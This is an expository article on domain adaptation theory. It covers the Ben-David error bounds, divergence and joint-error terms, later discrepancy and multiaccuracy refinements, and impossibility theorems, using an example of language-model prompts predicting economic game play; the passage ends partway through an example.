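# Predicting outcomes in a new setting without data from it: domain adaptation bounds and causal models

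## What it means to predict in a setting with no observed outcomes

A predictor is a rule that uses what someone knows about a case to guess its outcome. People fit predictors to cases whose outcomes they have seen, then often use them in a new setting, such as another hospital, another user's mail, or an experiment that nobody has run. Machine learning researchers call the study of this step domain adaptation, or domain generalization when the learner has no data from the new setting. Social scientists call much the same problem external validity. The central question is what anyone can guarantee about a predictor's accuracy in the new setting before seeing outcomes there.

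*General Social Agents* (Manning and Horton, 2026) works through a small example of using large language models as stand-ins for human subjects. A model's behavior depends on the instruction, or prompt, that the researcher gives it. Suppose the researcher has data from a dictator game, in which one player receives $20 and decides how much to give to a passive partner. Eight people gave $6, $6, $7, $7, $8, $8, $9 and $9. The researcher now wants to predict play in a public goods game for which no data exist. Three players get $5 each and put any part of it into a common pot, which the experimenter triples and splits equally among them.

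Without special instructions, the model in the example offers too little in the dictator game, only $3 or $4. The prompts "You randomly choose numbers between 6 and 9" and "You are self-interested but fair" both raise its offers to between $6 and $9, and the old data give no reason to prefer one over the other. But the number prompt is useless in the public goods game, where players have only $5 and cannot contribute $6. The usual precaution of testing the prompts on a held-out portion of the eight offers does not help, because the number prompt passes on any split. Manning and Horton describe this as overfitting to the whole data-generating process rather than to the training data.

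A second known game helps somewhat. If people in a $5 dictator game give $1, $1, $1, $2, $2 and $2, the number prompt fails there and the fairness prompt plausibly fits. But a rule like "give between a fifth and just under half of the money" fits too. In the public goods game, that rule predicts contributions between $1 and $2.50. The fairness prompt might well predict the full $5, because each contributed dollar becomes three and one of those returns to the contributor, so contributing costs nothing. Even many more dictator offers could not show how people behave when giving is free, because dictators lose every dollar they give.

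Manning and Horton write that without training data from the new setting, "no standard statistical procedure ensures predictive accuracy". They cite *A theory of learning from different domains* by Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010) and *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* by Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023). Citing Judea Pearl's book *Causality*, they add that in theory "only a fully specified causal model could guarantee accurate predictions". A causal model describes the mechanism that produces each variable from its causes.

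The paper makes the claim twice more, and the changes in wording change what is claimed. In the introduction, the claim concerns "arbitrary new environments" and the model has to be "correctly specified". The conclusion drops the word "standard", refers to "entirely novel domains", and requires a model that is both fully specified and correct. Denying that any procedure works in arbitrary environments is a fairly weak claim, because it leaves open what a procedure can do in one environment that the researcher already knows a good deal about. Requiring a fully specified model is also more demanding than requiring one that is correct in the parts the prediction depends on. So whether the claim holds depends on what counts as a setting, as data from it, and as a guarantee.

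### Domains, hypotheses and error

Ben-David and colleagues define a domain as a distribution D over inputs paired with a labelling rule f, which gives the probability that the outcome for an input x is 1 rather than 0. The source domain, with distribution D_S and rule f_S, supplies the labelled training data. The target domain, with D_T and f_T, is where the predictor will be used. In their running example, the source is the mail of a spam filter's current users and the target is the mail of a new user, who receives a different mix of messages and may sometimes disagree with the current users about what counts as spam.

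A hypothesis h is a predictor, a function from inputs to 0 or 1, and the hypothesis class H is the set of predictors from which the learner may choose. The source error ε_S(h) is the probability that h is wrong on a random case from the source:

ε_S(h) = E |h(x) − f_S(x)|, with x drawn from D_S.

The target error ε_T(h) has the same definition, with T in place of S. This is the error we want to know, but we cannot compute it directly without target outcomes.

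The games need small adjustments to fit this scheme. Contributions are amounts of money, so error has to be measured as an average distance instead of the chance of a mistake. The games also need a shared input space, since *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (Kouw and Loog, 2018) reserves the term domain adaptation for cases where source and target have the same kinds of input and outcome and only the probabilities differ. A dictator game and a public goods game share an input space only if the input is something like the text of the instructions. The source and target distributions then each put all their weight on a different text.

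### The ordinary guarantee

If the source and target are the same domain, we can estimate a fixed predictor's error by counting its mistakes on n labelled cases from that domain that played no part in choosing it. Each case is like a coin toss that lands on "wrong" with probability equal to the true error, so the observed fraction of mistakes varies around the true error with a standard deviation of at most √(0.25/n). *Generalization in Classification*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, calculates that one standard deviation is at most one percentage point with 2,500 cases, and that with 10,000 the estimate is within a point of the truth with about 95% confidence. These figures rely on a large-sample approximation. Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any n, requires about 15,000 cases to rule out a one-point miss in a given direction with the same confidence.

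This argument holds however the predictor works internally, provided that the fresh cases had no influence on the choice of predictor and come from the distribution in which it will be used. As Kouw and Loog point out, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the distance between an average and its own expected value, not the distance to some other expected value. Ten thousand more dictator offers would give a very precise estimate of the error in the dictator game, but no bound on the error in a different game.

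*Environment and Distribution Shift*, another chapter of the same textbook, describes a real case of this. A startup wanted a blood test for a disease that mostly affects older men. Blood from healthy older men was hard to get, so the company collected its healthy samples from university students. A classifier could have told the two groups apart almost perfectly, and a held-out test would have shown the same accuracy, since its samples would have come from the same students and patients. But the groups also differed in age, hormone levels and physical activity, and those differences would mostly have been absent among real patients.

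Training is harder to vouch for than testing. The learner looks through a whole class and picks the member with the fewest mistakes on the training data, and that member's record flatters it, much as the luckiest of many coin-tossers looks skilled. For a finite class of |H| predictors Kouw and Loog give the standard bound: with probability 1 − δ, the true error exceeds the training error by at most

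√( (log |H| + log(2/δ)) / 2n ).

With 10,000 cases and δ = 0.05, the margin is about 0.023 for a class of a thousand predictors and 0.030 for a class of a million. Having more predictors to choose from widens the margin only a little, as long as the data are plentiful and the distribution doesn't change.

Most useful classes are infinite, so we can't measure their size by counting members. We can use the VC dimension instead, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. It is the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. For example, if three points in the plane do not lie on one line, then however we label them 0 or 1, some straight line has the 1s on one side and the 0s on the other. This is not true of any four points. If two opposite corners of a square are labeled 1 and the other two are labeled 0, no straight line separates them. The VC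 dimension of straight lines in the plane is therefore three, and for linear rules on inputs with d coordinates it is d + 1.

If a class of models can match any labelling of the training data, it would have fit perfectly whatever the truth was, so a perfect fit is no evidence that the true error is low. Once the number of training cases, n, far exceeds the VC dimension, the class cannot match most labellings, and a good fit becomes some evidence of low true error. The gap between training error and true error then shrinks roughly like √(VC/n), where VC is the VC dimension.

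### How much of the target the learner can see

"No data from the target" can describe quite different situations.

| What the learner has from the target | Spam filter for a new user | The public goods game |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The user has not signed up yet | Nobody has chosen the game yet |
| Unlabelled inputs | The user's mail, unsorted | The instructions and a list of players |
| A few labels | Some messages the user has marked | A pilot session with a dozen players |
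| Many labels | Thousands of marked messages | The full experiment |

With many target labels, the ordinary guarantee applies directly, and the source data are helpful but not necessary. By the coin-toss argument, even a hundred random labels are enough to estimate a fixed predictor's target error to within about ten percentage points. The hard cases are in the top two rows, which differ enough that *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) records for each impossibility result whether the learner sees the target's inputs.

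Unsupervised domain adaptation means learning from labelled source data plus unlabelled target inputs. Klivans and colleagues study this setting, as do Ben-David and colleagues in their best-known bound, though they also treat the case of a few target labels separately. Manning and Horton cite both works for a slightly different situation, in which the researcher has seen no play in the new game but can read its rules. The rules give the researcher some information about the new game, but a single description falls well short of a sample of inputs that overlaps with the source.

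### What can change between source and target

We can split the joint distribution of inputs x and outcomes y into either the distribution of inputs and the probability of each outcome given the input, or the frequencies of the outcomes and the distribution of inputs given the outcome. Each named kind of shift holds one of these parts fixed between settings.

Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes, but the probability of each outcome given the input stays the same. Kouw and Loog imagine a visitor who asks people on a city's main square whether the city is overpopulated. People from the crowded centre say yes, people from the outskirts say no, and the square is full of people from the centre. If the input is how far someone lives from the centre, people at any given distance answer the same way on the square as in the whole city, but the mix of distances is different.

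Under label shift, the outcome frequencies change but the distribution of inputs given the outcome stays the same. Diagnosis from symptoms is the standard example, since diseases cause symptoms and become more or less common over time. Suppose 90% of ill people and 10% of healthy people have a fever. If half the patients are ill, a feverish patient is ill with probability 0.9. If only a tenth are ill, the probability falls to 0.5, even though the fever rates among ill and healthy people are unchanged.

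In the remaining case, often called concept shift, the relation between input and outcome changes. *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives the example of soft drinks, which Americans call by different names in different regions, so the correct label for the same drink depends on the region. Kouw and Loog state that adaptation is impossible in this case without labelled target data, because estimating how outcomes depend on inputs requires seeing the two together.

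Covariate shift is less harmless than it sounds, because assuming a fixed rule from inputs to outcomes helps prediction only where the source data contain inputs like those of the target. Manning and Horton classify the move from a $20 to a $5 dictator game as covariate shift, with the stake as the input. Even if one fixed rule links stakes to offers, the source data include offers only at a stake of $20, so we cannot tell from them what offers to expect at $5.

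### What a guarantee can be

No classifier can be guaranteed to do better than a coin toss on every possible target. For example, a target could have the same pictures of cats and dogs as the source, but with all the labels swapped. A classifier with 2% error in the source would have 98% error there, and nobody could detect the swap from the unlabelled pictures.

A more modest guarantee covers every target that satisfies a stated assumption, such as covariate shift with enough overlap between the source and target inputs. Most of the useful theorems have this form. Ben-David and colleagues note that absolute bounds on the target error would require assuming a specific relationship between source and target. They assume none, so their bounds are relative to how well the best single predictor could do in both domains at once. A causal model's guarantees are also conditional, because they hold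 only if the model is right. Manning and Horton's claim is therefore a little uneven, since it compares a procedure that has to succeed with no assumptions to a model that makes very strong ones. *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (2022) describes the structural assumptions that researchers place on shifts between domains as "often difficult to justify and impossible to test".

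One can also make a guarantee about a population of targets rather than about each target. Manning and Horton do this with a random sample of 1,500 games from a family of 883,320. A guarantee about the average does not ensure a small error in any particular game, since an average error of 5% over a hundred games is compatible with total failure in five of them. *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* proposes an intermediate guarantee, a limit on the error that holds with a chosen probability for a domain drawn at random from the population. As that probability approaches 1, the limit approaches the worst-case error.

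A method without a guarantee can still work. Even when the distribution stays the same, guaranteeing a deep neural network's accuracy in advance from the standard theory might take trillions of training examples, according to *Generalization in Classification*, but in practice thousands are often enough. Predictors sometimes stay accurate when the domain changes too, and "self-interested but fair" may turn out to describe the public goods game very well. Without a guarantee, though, we can't tell whether a prediction will hold in a particular case until the outcomes arrive. A guarantee can also be valid but too weak to be useful. For example, a theorem might limit the target error to 60% on a yes-or-no question, where flipping a coin has an expected error of only 50%.

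## The Ben-David bound on error in a new domain

A predictor's error in the target domain is at most the sum of its source error, a measure of how much the two domains' input distributions differ, and a measure of how much their labelling rules conflict. Ben-David and colleagues prove two bounds of this kind. Each depends partly on target outcomes, which the learner has not seen.

### A first bound, with total variation distance

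The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one set of inputs. If 30% of a new user's mail is in French, compared with 5% of the current users' mail, the distance is at least 0.25. Ben-David and colleagues double this number, so their measure d₁ runs from 0 for identical distributions to 2 for distributions that never overlap. Their first theorem is

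ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + d₁(D_S, D_T) + min{ E_S|f_S(x) − f_T(x)|, E_T|f_S(x) − f_T(x)| },

where E_S and E_T are averages over source and target inputs.

The proof changes the source into the target in two steps. The first step keeps the source inputs but measures h's error against the target's labelling rule, which changes the error by at most the average difference between the two rules over source inputs. The second step keeps the target's rule and switches to target inputs. This changes the error by at most d₁, because the switch cannot change the probability of any set by more than the total variation distance. Taking the steps in the other order gives the average over target inputs instead, so we can use whichever average is smaller.

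Nobody can estimate d₁ from samples without knowing more about the distributions. If we collect a thousand messages from each of two mailboxes and no message appears in both samples, the set of messages in the first sample has frequency 1 in that sample and 0 in the other. The estimated distance is then the maximum, even if the mailboxes receive the same kind of mail. A better method would not help in general. If the source is uniform over a trillion possible inputs and the target is uniform over a random half of them, the total variation distance is 0.5. But a thousand draws from each would almost certainly contain no repeats, and they would look just like two samples from a single distribution.

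The distance is also too strict. It counts every difference between the domains, including differences that have no effect on the predictors under consideration.

### Divergence and joint error

The second bound compares the domains only on sets of inputs where two predictors in the hypothesis class H disagree. Write ε_S(h, h′) for the probability that h and h′ give different predictions on a random source input, and ε_T(h, h′) for the same probability in the target. The HΔH-divergence is

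d_HΔH(D_S, D_T) = 2 · max |ε_S(h, h′) − ε_T(h, h′)|,

with the maximum over all pairs h, h′ in H. (Strictly it is a supremum, since a class may approach the largest value without reaching it.) The name HΔH refers to the collection of disagreement sets.

This divergence is never larger than d₁ and can be far smaller. Suppose the interval from 0 to 1 is divided into a thousand equal strips, with source inputs spread evenly over the odd strips and target inputs spread evenly over the even ones. The domains have no inputs in common, so d₁ is 2. If H contains only threshold predictors, which predict 1 for inputs at or above some cut-off and 0 below it, two predictors disagree exactly on the interval between their cut-offs. The source and target probabilities of any such interval differ by at most 0.002, the probability of one strip, so the divergence is twice that, 0.004.

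A richer class has more disagreement sets, so its divergence is at least as large. Redko and colleagues illustrate this with source and target samples so mixed that a linear classifier cannot separate them, though a nonlinear one does so fairly well. Enlarging the class to fit both domains better therefore risks a larger divergence.

The other new quantity is the joint error λ. Let h\* be the predictor in H with the smallest sum of source error and target error. Then

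λ = ε_S(h\*) + ε_T(h\*).

If λ is large, no single predictor in the class does well in both domains, and good performance in the source is little reason to expect good performance in the target. The second bound is

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d_HΔH(D_S, D_T) + λ.

### The proof

The proof uses only the triangle inequality. If two predictors disagree about an input, a third predictor must disagree with at least one of them. So the disagreement between the first two is at most the sum of their disagreements with the third. The same holds when a labelling rule replaces one of the predictors. Using h\* as the third predictor gives the bound in three steps.

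1. In the target, h can be wrong only where h\* is wrong or where h and h\* disagree: ε_T(h) ≤ ε_T(h\*) + ε_T(h, h\*).
2. Both h and h\* belong to H, so their rates of disagreement in the two domains differ by at most half the divergence: ε_T(h, h\*) ≤ ε_S(h, h\*) + ½ d_HΔH.
3. In the source, h and h\* can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong: ε_S(h, h\*) ≤ ε_S(h) + ε_S(h\*).

Substituting the third line into the second and the second into the first gives

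ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d_HΔH + ε_S(h\*) + ε_T(h\*),

and the last two terms add up to λ.

Only the second step moves from one domain to the other. It compares predictions with each other, so unlabelled inputs are enough to measure the gap between the domains. The other two steps involve outcomes, and the target outcomes enter only through the error of h\*.

With samples in place of the true distributions, the bound needs a margin for chance. Suppose the learner has m′ unlabelled inputs from each domain, and write d̂ for the divergence between the two samples and VC for the VC dimension of H. With probability at least 1 − δ, every h in H satisfies

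ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d̂ + 4√( (2·VC·log(2m′) + log(2/δ)) / m′ ) + λ.

The source error in this formula is the true error, which we can estimate from labelled source data with the ordinary guarantee. For threshold predictors, whose VC dimension is 1, the margin is about 0.19 with 10,000 inputs from each domain and δ = 0.05, and about 0.02 with a million. A linear classifier that uses 1,600 word counts has VC dimension 1,601. Its margin is 0.86 with a million messages from each domain, and reducing it to 0.1 takes about a hundred million. These are worst-case figures, and the sampling error in a real problem may be much smaller.

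### Estimating the divergence with a classifier

To estimate the divergence, we can train a classifier to tell the domains apart. Take equal numbers of source and target inputs, and let the classifier guess "source" on some set A and "target" elsewhere. If A contains a share s of the source sample and a share t of the target sample, the classifier is wrong on 1 − s of the source inputs and t of the target inputs. Its overall error is ½(1 − (s − t)), so s − t equals one minus twice the error. The best classifier has the largest gap between s and t, which gives

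d̂ = 2(1 − 2·err),

where err is the smallest error that any permitted classifier achieves. If the best one does no better than a coin toss, the divergence is 0. If it separates the samples perfectly, the divergence is 2. The permitted classifiers here are the ones that pick out a disagreement set of H or its complement, and there are usually more of these than there are predictors in H.

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues point out in *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation* that even approximating the smallest error a linear domain classifier can achieve is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it quickly on every dataset. They instead minimized a smooth substitute for the number of mistakes and used the resulting classifier's error to estimate the divergence. That error may be higher than the smallest possible error, which makes the estimate too low, and a valid bound needs an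 estimate that is never too low. In their later experiments, Ben-David and colleagues also trained the domain classifier within H instead of the larger class of disagreement sets, which can lower the estimate further. So a high estimate is good evidence that the domains differ, but a low one may only mean that training did not find a good enough classifier.

The 2006 experiments show that the estimated distance can be a poor guide to the actual error. The task was to label words with their parts of speech, with *Wall Street Journal* text as the source and biomedical abstracts as the target. The tagger learned from about 2,500 labelled words of newspaper text, and the researchers estimated the distance from 500,000 unlabelled words in each domain. With the original three million features, a linear classifier separated the domains so well that the estimate was 1.796 out of a possible 2. Half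 of this is about 0.9, which would make the bound useless, but the tagger was wrong on only 25% of the biomedical words. Compressing the features into 200 random combinations cut the estimate to 0.223, but the error rose to 56%. The compression made the domains harder to tell apart partly by discarding information that the tagger needed in both.

### An example with thresholds

Let source inputs be uniform on [0, 1], with outcome 1 for inputs at or above 0.7 and 0 for inputs below it. Target inputs are uniform on [0.2, 1.2], and the class H contains all threshold predictors. Any two of these predictors disagree on an interval, so the divergence depends on the interval whose probability differs most between the domains. The interval from 0 to 0.2 contains 20% of source inputs and no target inputs, and no other interval has a larger difference. Half the divergence is therefore 0.2.

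Given enough source data, the learner finds the threshold 0.7, which has no source error. This threshold's error in the target domain depends on the labelling rule there.

| When the target outcome is 1 | λ | Bound on target error | Actual target error |
|---|---|---|---|
| At or above 0.7 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| At or above 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| From 0.7 to 1, but not above 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Never | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

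In the first row, the threshold 0.7 is right everywhere, so λ is 0. If the true target threshold is 0.9, a predictor with threshold 0.7 misclassifies the 20% of target inputs that lie between 0.7 and 0.9. Moving the predictor's threshold up towards 0.9 removes target errors but adds source errors at the same rate. The sum of the two error rates stays at 0.2, so λ is 0.2.

In all four cases, the learner has the same source inputs with their outcomes and the same target inputs without outcomes. These data don't determine whether λ is 0, 0.2 or 0.3, and therefore which bound applies. Choosing a different predictor doesn't solve this problem. A threshold of 0.9 would have no error in the second case but an error of 0.2 in the first.

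Covariate shift does not guarantee that λ is 0. In the third row the assumption holds, because the two rules agree wherever the inputs overlap. But the outcomes change above 1, where there are no source data, as with the $5 dictator game. Assuming that one threshold is right for both domains would rule this case out and make λ equal to 0, but that is a stronger assumption than covariate shift.

In the last row the target error equals the bound, so no tighter sum of these same three terms can hold for every problem. In other problems the bound can be far above the target error, so a large value is not evidence that the predictor will fail.

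### Why the learner cannot observe λ

In ordinary learning, if no predictor in the class H fits the labelling rule, every predictor in H makes many mistakes on a large enough training set, so a poor choice of class can be detected. Ben-David and colleagues noted in 2006 that this check fails in domain adaptation, because a rule can match some predictor in H throughout the source and still be far from every predictor in H in the target. They thought such cases do not occur in realistic problems with a rich enough class, because the labelling rule is usually about as simple in one domain as in the other.

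The assumption that λ is small is a judgement about typical problems, and it is more convincing for some than for others. Parts of speech depend on general features of English, and most words of praise are favourable in reviews of both books and kitchen equipment. In such cases one predictor may well be accurate in both domains. When Ben-David and colleagues tested their theory on product reviews, they treated λ as negligible and left it out of the calculation. They explained that they had no general way to estimate λ because doing so requires an estimate of the target error of h\*, and anyone with enough labelled target data for that would not need to adapt a source predictor.

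Using the bound to limit the target error therefore requires outside knowledge of λ. If λ is known to be at most 0.05, for example, source labels and unlabelled target inputs can establish a limit on the target error. Without such knowledge, no amount of this data can establish that limit. A 2010 impossibility theorem shows that some control over λ is necessary in the worst case.

### Later versions of the bound

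The original theorem covers yes-or-no outcomes. Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009), in *Domain Adaptation*, extended it to other kinds of prediction using the discrepancy distance. Let L_S(h, h′) be the average loss of h in the source when the predictions of h′ are treated as correct, and L_T(h, h′) the same average in the target. The loss could be, for example, the distance between two predicted amounts of money. The discrepancy is the largest value of |L_S(h, h′) − L_T(h, h′)| over all pairs in the class. When the loss counts mistakes, the discrepancy is half the HΔH-divergence.

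The idea also applies to the dictator and public goods games, where the outcome is an amount of money. Suppose two prompts predict the same offers in the dictator game, but in the public goods game one predicts a contribution of $5 and the other $2.50. The discrepancy between the games is then at least $2.50, half of the most a player can contribute, so the bound is weak.

Mansour and colleagues also rearranged the proof. Let h_S\* and h_T\* be the best predictors in the class for the source and for the target. If the loss is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality, then

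L_T(h, f_T) ≤ L_T(h_T\*, f_T) + L_S(h, h_S\*) + disc(D_S, D_T) + L_S(h_S\*, h_T\*).

Absolute error meets these conditions, but squared error does not obey the triangle inequality. To compare the new bound with the Ben-David bound, suppose that the two input distributions are identical, that one predictor is best in both domains with an error of 10% in each, and that the learner has found it. The Ben-David bound adds the source error of 10% to a λ of 20% and gives 30%, while the new bound gives 10%, which is the predictor's actual target error. However, the new bound still contains two terms that depend on h_T\*, and finding h_T\* requires target outcomes.

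The proof uses the divergence only to compare h with h\*, so there is no need to maximize over every pair of predictors. A 2019 version of the discrepancy, described in *On Localized Discrepancy for Domain Adaptation* (2020), keeps h fixed and maximizes only over the other predictor. We can estimate this version from unlabelled data, and it is never larger than the full discrepancy. The 2020 paper restricts the maximum further, to only part of the class. The proof requires that part to include h\*, and it is hard to know how small the part can be without target labels. *Best-Effort Adaptation* (2023) argues that such local discrepancies can't be estimated in standard domain adaptation, so an algorithm can't use the resulting bounds.

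Many other bounds use a different measure of distance but keep a term like λ. Redko and colleagues list 24 groups of bounds in a table and mark 16 as containing a term that nobody can estimate.

Chen and Xia (2025), in *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts*, set out to remove this obstacle. They start from a flaw in bounds that average the difference between f_S and f_T. Where the source has no inputs, as above 1 in the threshold example, f_S is arbitrary, so the average has no definite value. Their solution is to pair source inputs with nearby target inputs, using a method called optimal transport that finds the cheapest way to move one distribution onto the other. They then compare the outcomes within each pair. The bound is

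ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + L_h·L′·(distance between the inputs) + L·(difference between paired outcomes).

Here L_h limits how fast the prediction can change as the input changes. L and L′ limit how fast the loss can change with the true outcome and with the prediction. All three must be finite, which excludes threshold predictors, since their output jumps from 0 to 1. More importantly, the estimate of the last term uses labelled samples from both domains. Chen and Xia tested the bound on data about the heat stability of enzymes, training on the largest enzyme family and treating 179 others as targets. The errors were mostly just below the estimated bounds, but the calculation had used the outcomes in those families, which could also be used to measure the target error directly. The bound may help to explain a failure by separating the effect of new inputs from that of changed outcomes, but it cannot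 certify accuracy before any target outcomes are available.

### Shift multiaccuracy

In November 2026, Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, showed that one term of the classical bound is unnecessary. Suppose a learner picks the predictor with the lowest source error in the class, and call that error opt. The version of the bound tied to one hypothesis then limits the target error to

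opt + λ + disc_h,

where disc_h is the largest amount by which any f in H disagrees with h more often in the target than in the source. The source error of h\* is already part of λ and is at least opt, so the bound in effect charges for imperfect source performance twice. Stavropoulos asked whether a learner could do without the separate opt term.

The answer depends on a new measure, the shift multiaccuracy error:

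SMAE(h) = max over f in H of [ ε_T(h, f) − ε_S(f) ].

If the measure is zero, then h disagrees with each f on target inputs no more often than f is wrong in the source. So h must agree closely on target inputs with every predictor that has low source error, including h\* if λ is small. Computing the measure requires source labels and target inputs, but not target labels.

A bound on the target error follows in two steps. By the triangle inequality, ε_T(h) ≤ ε_T(h\*) + ε_T(h, h\*). By the definition of SMAE, ε_T(h, h\*) ≤ ε_S(h\*) + SMAE(h). Together these give

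ε_T(h) ≤ SMAE(h) + λ.

To make SMAE small, Stavropoulos splits it into a part that training can reduce and a part that depends on the shift. The multiaccuracy error, MAE(h), has the same definition as SMAE(h) but uses source inputs throughout: it is the largest value of ε_S(h, f) − ε_S(f). Moving from source inputs to target inputs raises the disagreement between h and any f by at most disc_h, so SMAE(h) ≤ MAE(h) + disc_h. The full bound is

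ε_T(h) ≤ MAE(h) + disc_h + λ.

For any given h, this bound is at least as good as the classical one, because the triangle inequality makes MAE(h) no larger than the source error of h. It can be better because MAE(h) can be close to zero even when every predictor in the class makes many mistakes. An algorithm from 2018 finds such an h by repeatedly calling an agnostic learner, which comes close to the best predictor in the class without assuming that any predictor in it is perfect. The predictor it returns is generally randomized, so it may give different answers for the same input.

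Suppose, for example, that 90% of outcomes are 1 whatever the input, that source and target are identical, and that the class contains only "always 1" and "always 0". The best choice is "always 1", with an error of 10%. It disagrees with "always 0" 100% of the time, but "always 0" is wrong only 90% of the time, so the multiaccuracy error of "always 1" is 0.1. A predictor that answers 1 at random with probability 0.9 disagrees with "always 1" 10% of the time and with "always 0" 90% of the time. These match the error rates of "always 1" and "always 0", so the random predictor's multiaccuracy error is 0. Since λ is 0.2, the guarantee is 30% for "always 1" and 20% for the random predictor.

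But in this case the randomized predictor is wrong 18% of the time, compared with 10% for "always 1". Its advantage is that it protects against other labelling rules the target might have. Stavropoulos proves that SMAE(h) equals the largest amount by which the target error of h can exceed λ, over every possible labelling of the target inputs. If all target outcomes were 0, for example, "always 1" would have an error of 1 and λ would be 0.9, an excess of 0.1. The randomized predictor would have an error of 0.9 and no excess. Minimizing SMAE therefore gives the best possible guarantee of the form "λ plus a constant", but not necessarily the lowest error on the actual target.

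The guarantee is still only as informative as the learner's knowledge of λ. In the threshold example, the predictor with threshold 0.7 makes no source errors, so there is no opt term to remove. Its shift multiaccuracy error is 0.2 whatever the target's labelling rule is. Adding λ gives the same limits as before, 0.2 if the true threshold stays at 0.7 and 0.4 if it moves to 0.9.

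## Why no learner can succeed on every target

The Ben-David bound depends on λ, which a learner cannot observe without target outcomes. No method can succeed on every target, even if it uses the target inputs to choose a predictor instead of only to assess one, because the learner can receive exactly the same data from two targets with opposite outcomes.

### Two targets, one set of data

Suppose that a learner has labelled source data and nothing from the target. Whatever it does with the data, it ends up with some predictor h. Now take two possible targets, A and B, with the same inputs and opposite outcomes, like the cat and dog pictures with their labels swapped. On every target input, h is right in one of these targets and wrong in the other, so

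ε_A(h) + ε_B(h) = 1.

At least one of the two errors is therefore ½ or more. The learner cannot pick one predictor for A and another for B, because its source data are the same for both. If it picks partly at random, the equation holds for each predictor it might pick, so it also holds for the expected errors. Tossing a coin for every prediction gives an expected error of ½ in both targets, and no learner can guarantee a lower error in both.

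The worst-case error grows with the number of possible outcomes. With ten outcomes, we can construct ten targets so that, at every input, each outcome is correct in exactly one of them. A learner's error rates on the ten targets then add up to 9, so at least one of them is 0.9 or more. A similar argument applies when the outcome is an amount of money. In the public goods game, everyone might contribute nothing, or everyone might contribute the full $5. Any prediction between these amounts misses by a total of $5 across the two cases, so it misses by at least $2.50 in one of them.

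The argument does not depend on how the learner works, so a larger model, more source data or a stricter held-out test would not help. Fitting a causal model to the same data helps only if the model's assumptions exclude A or B, and the source data cannot confirm that they exclude the right one. Manning and Horton limit their claim to "standard" statistical procedures, but the claim does not need that limit if it is about arbitrary new environments.

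### Adding unlabelled target data

Target inputs are useful when the possible targets differ in their inputs. Redko and colleagues describe a case with three inputs on a line, where the outer two have outcome 1 and the middle one has outcome 0. The learner knows all three outcomes from the source but has to output a linear rule, and no linear rule gets all three right. A linear rule can be perfect if the target contains only the middle and left inputs, or only the middle and right inputs, but the two cases need different rules. A few unlabelled target inputs are enough to identify the right rule. Without them the learner has to guess, and any choice has an error of at least ½ in one of the two targets.

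Unlabelled target inputs cannot distinguish A from B, because both have the same input distribution and any sample of inputs, however large, is equally probable under both. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) applies the same reasoning to predictors that output a set of possible outcomes and are supposed to include the right one at a chosen rate for every class. More target inputs improve the estimate of the input distribution, but they cannot show which of the compatible outcome rules holds. Guarantees remain possible under covariate shift, label shift or another assumption that links the domains, because such an assumption excludes some targets before anyone collects a target label.

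The covariate shift assumption rules out one of A and B when their inputs also occur in the source, because the source then determines the outcomes for those inputs. If the target inputs never occur in the source, both remain possible.

### The two impossibility theorems

In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) asked which assumptions are enough for a learner to succeed. By their definition, an assumption is enough if a single learner can come within any chosen margin of the best predictor in the class, with any probability below 1, on every pair of domains that satisfies the assumption. The sample sizes may depend on the margin and the probability but not on the pair. The assumptions they considered were covariate shift, a small divergence and a small λ.

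In the main example, source and target points alternate along a line. The six source points are at positions 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11, all with outcome 0, and the six target points are at positions 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12, all with outcome 1. Covariate shift holds, because no input occurs in both domains. The class again contains all threshold predictors.

Two thresholds disagree on an interval, and any interval contains nearly equal numbers of source and target points, with a difference of at most one. The largest difference in probability is therefore 1/6, and the divergence is 1/3. To find λ, start with a cut-off of 2. This gets every target point right but is wrong about the five source points above it, for a total error of 5/6. Raising the cut-off by two positions corrects one source point and spoils one target point, so the total stays the same. No other cut-off does better, and λ is 5/6.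 (The paper gives rougher constants for this example, which differ from an exact count.)

A learner that sees six source points with outcome 0 will naturally predict 0 everywhere. This predictor has no source error, and the bound on its target error is 0 + 1/6 + 5/6 = 1. Its actual target error is also 1. But suppose the target outcomes were all 0 instead:

| Outcomes at the even positions | Divergence | λ | Bound for "always 0" | Actual target error |
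|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1 | 1/3 | 5/6 | 1 | 1 |
| All 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/6 | 0 |

The two rows are a pair like A and B. The learner has the same data in both, and whatever it predicts, its errors in the two rows add up to 1. With n points in each domain instead of six, the divergence is 2/n, so increasing n makes it as small as we like, but the errors still add up to 1.

This is the idea behind the theorem that covariate shift and a small divergence are not enough. The theorem applies to any class whose VC dimension is much smaller than the number of possible inputs. For any positive number, there are a source and a set of target inputs whose divergence is below that number and on which every learner can fail. Whatever the learner and the sample sizes, some outcome rule consistent with covariate shift gives the learner a target error of at least ½ with probability at least ½. This is because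 every possible dataset leads the learner to an error of at least ½ in A or in B, so the datasets that cause failure in one of the two must have a probability of at least ½. In each row of the table, some constant predictor makes no mistakes, so the failure is not due to a hard target.

The other theorem shows that covariate shift and a small λ are not enough. Suppose the source inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Their outcome is 0 below 0.85, 1 from 0.85 to 0.95, and 0 again above 0.95. The target inputs all lie in the small part of this range above 0.95, where they alternate with the source inputs on a fine grid, so again no input occurs in both domains. The target outcomes are either all 0 or all 1.

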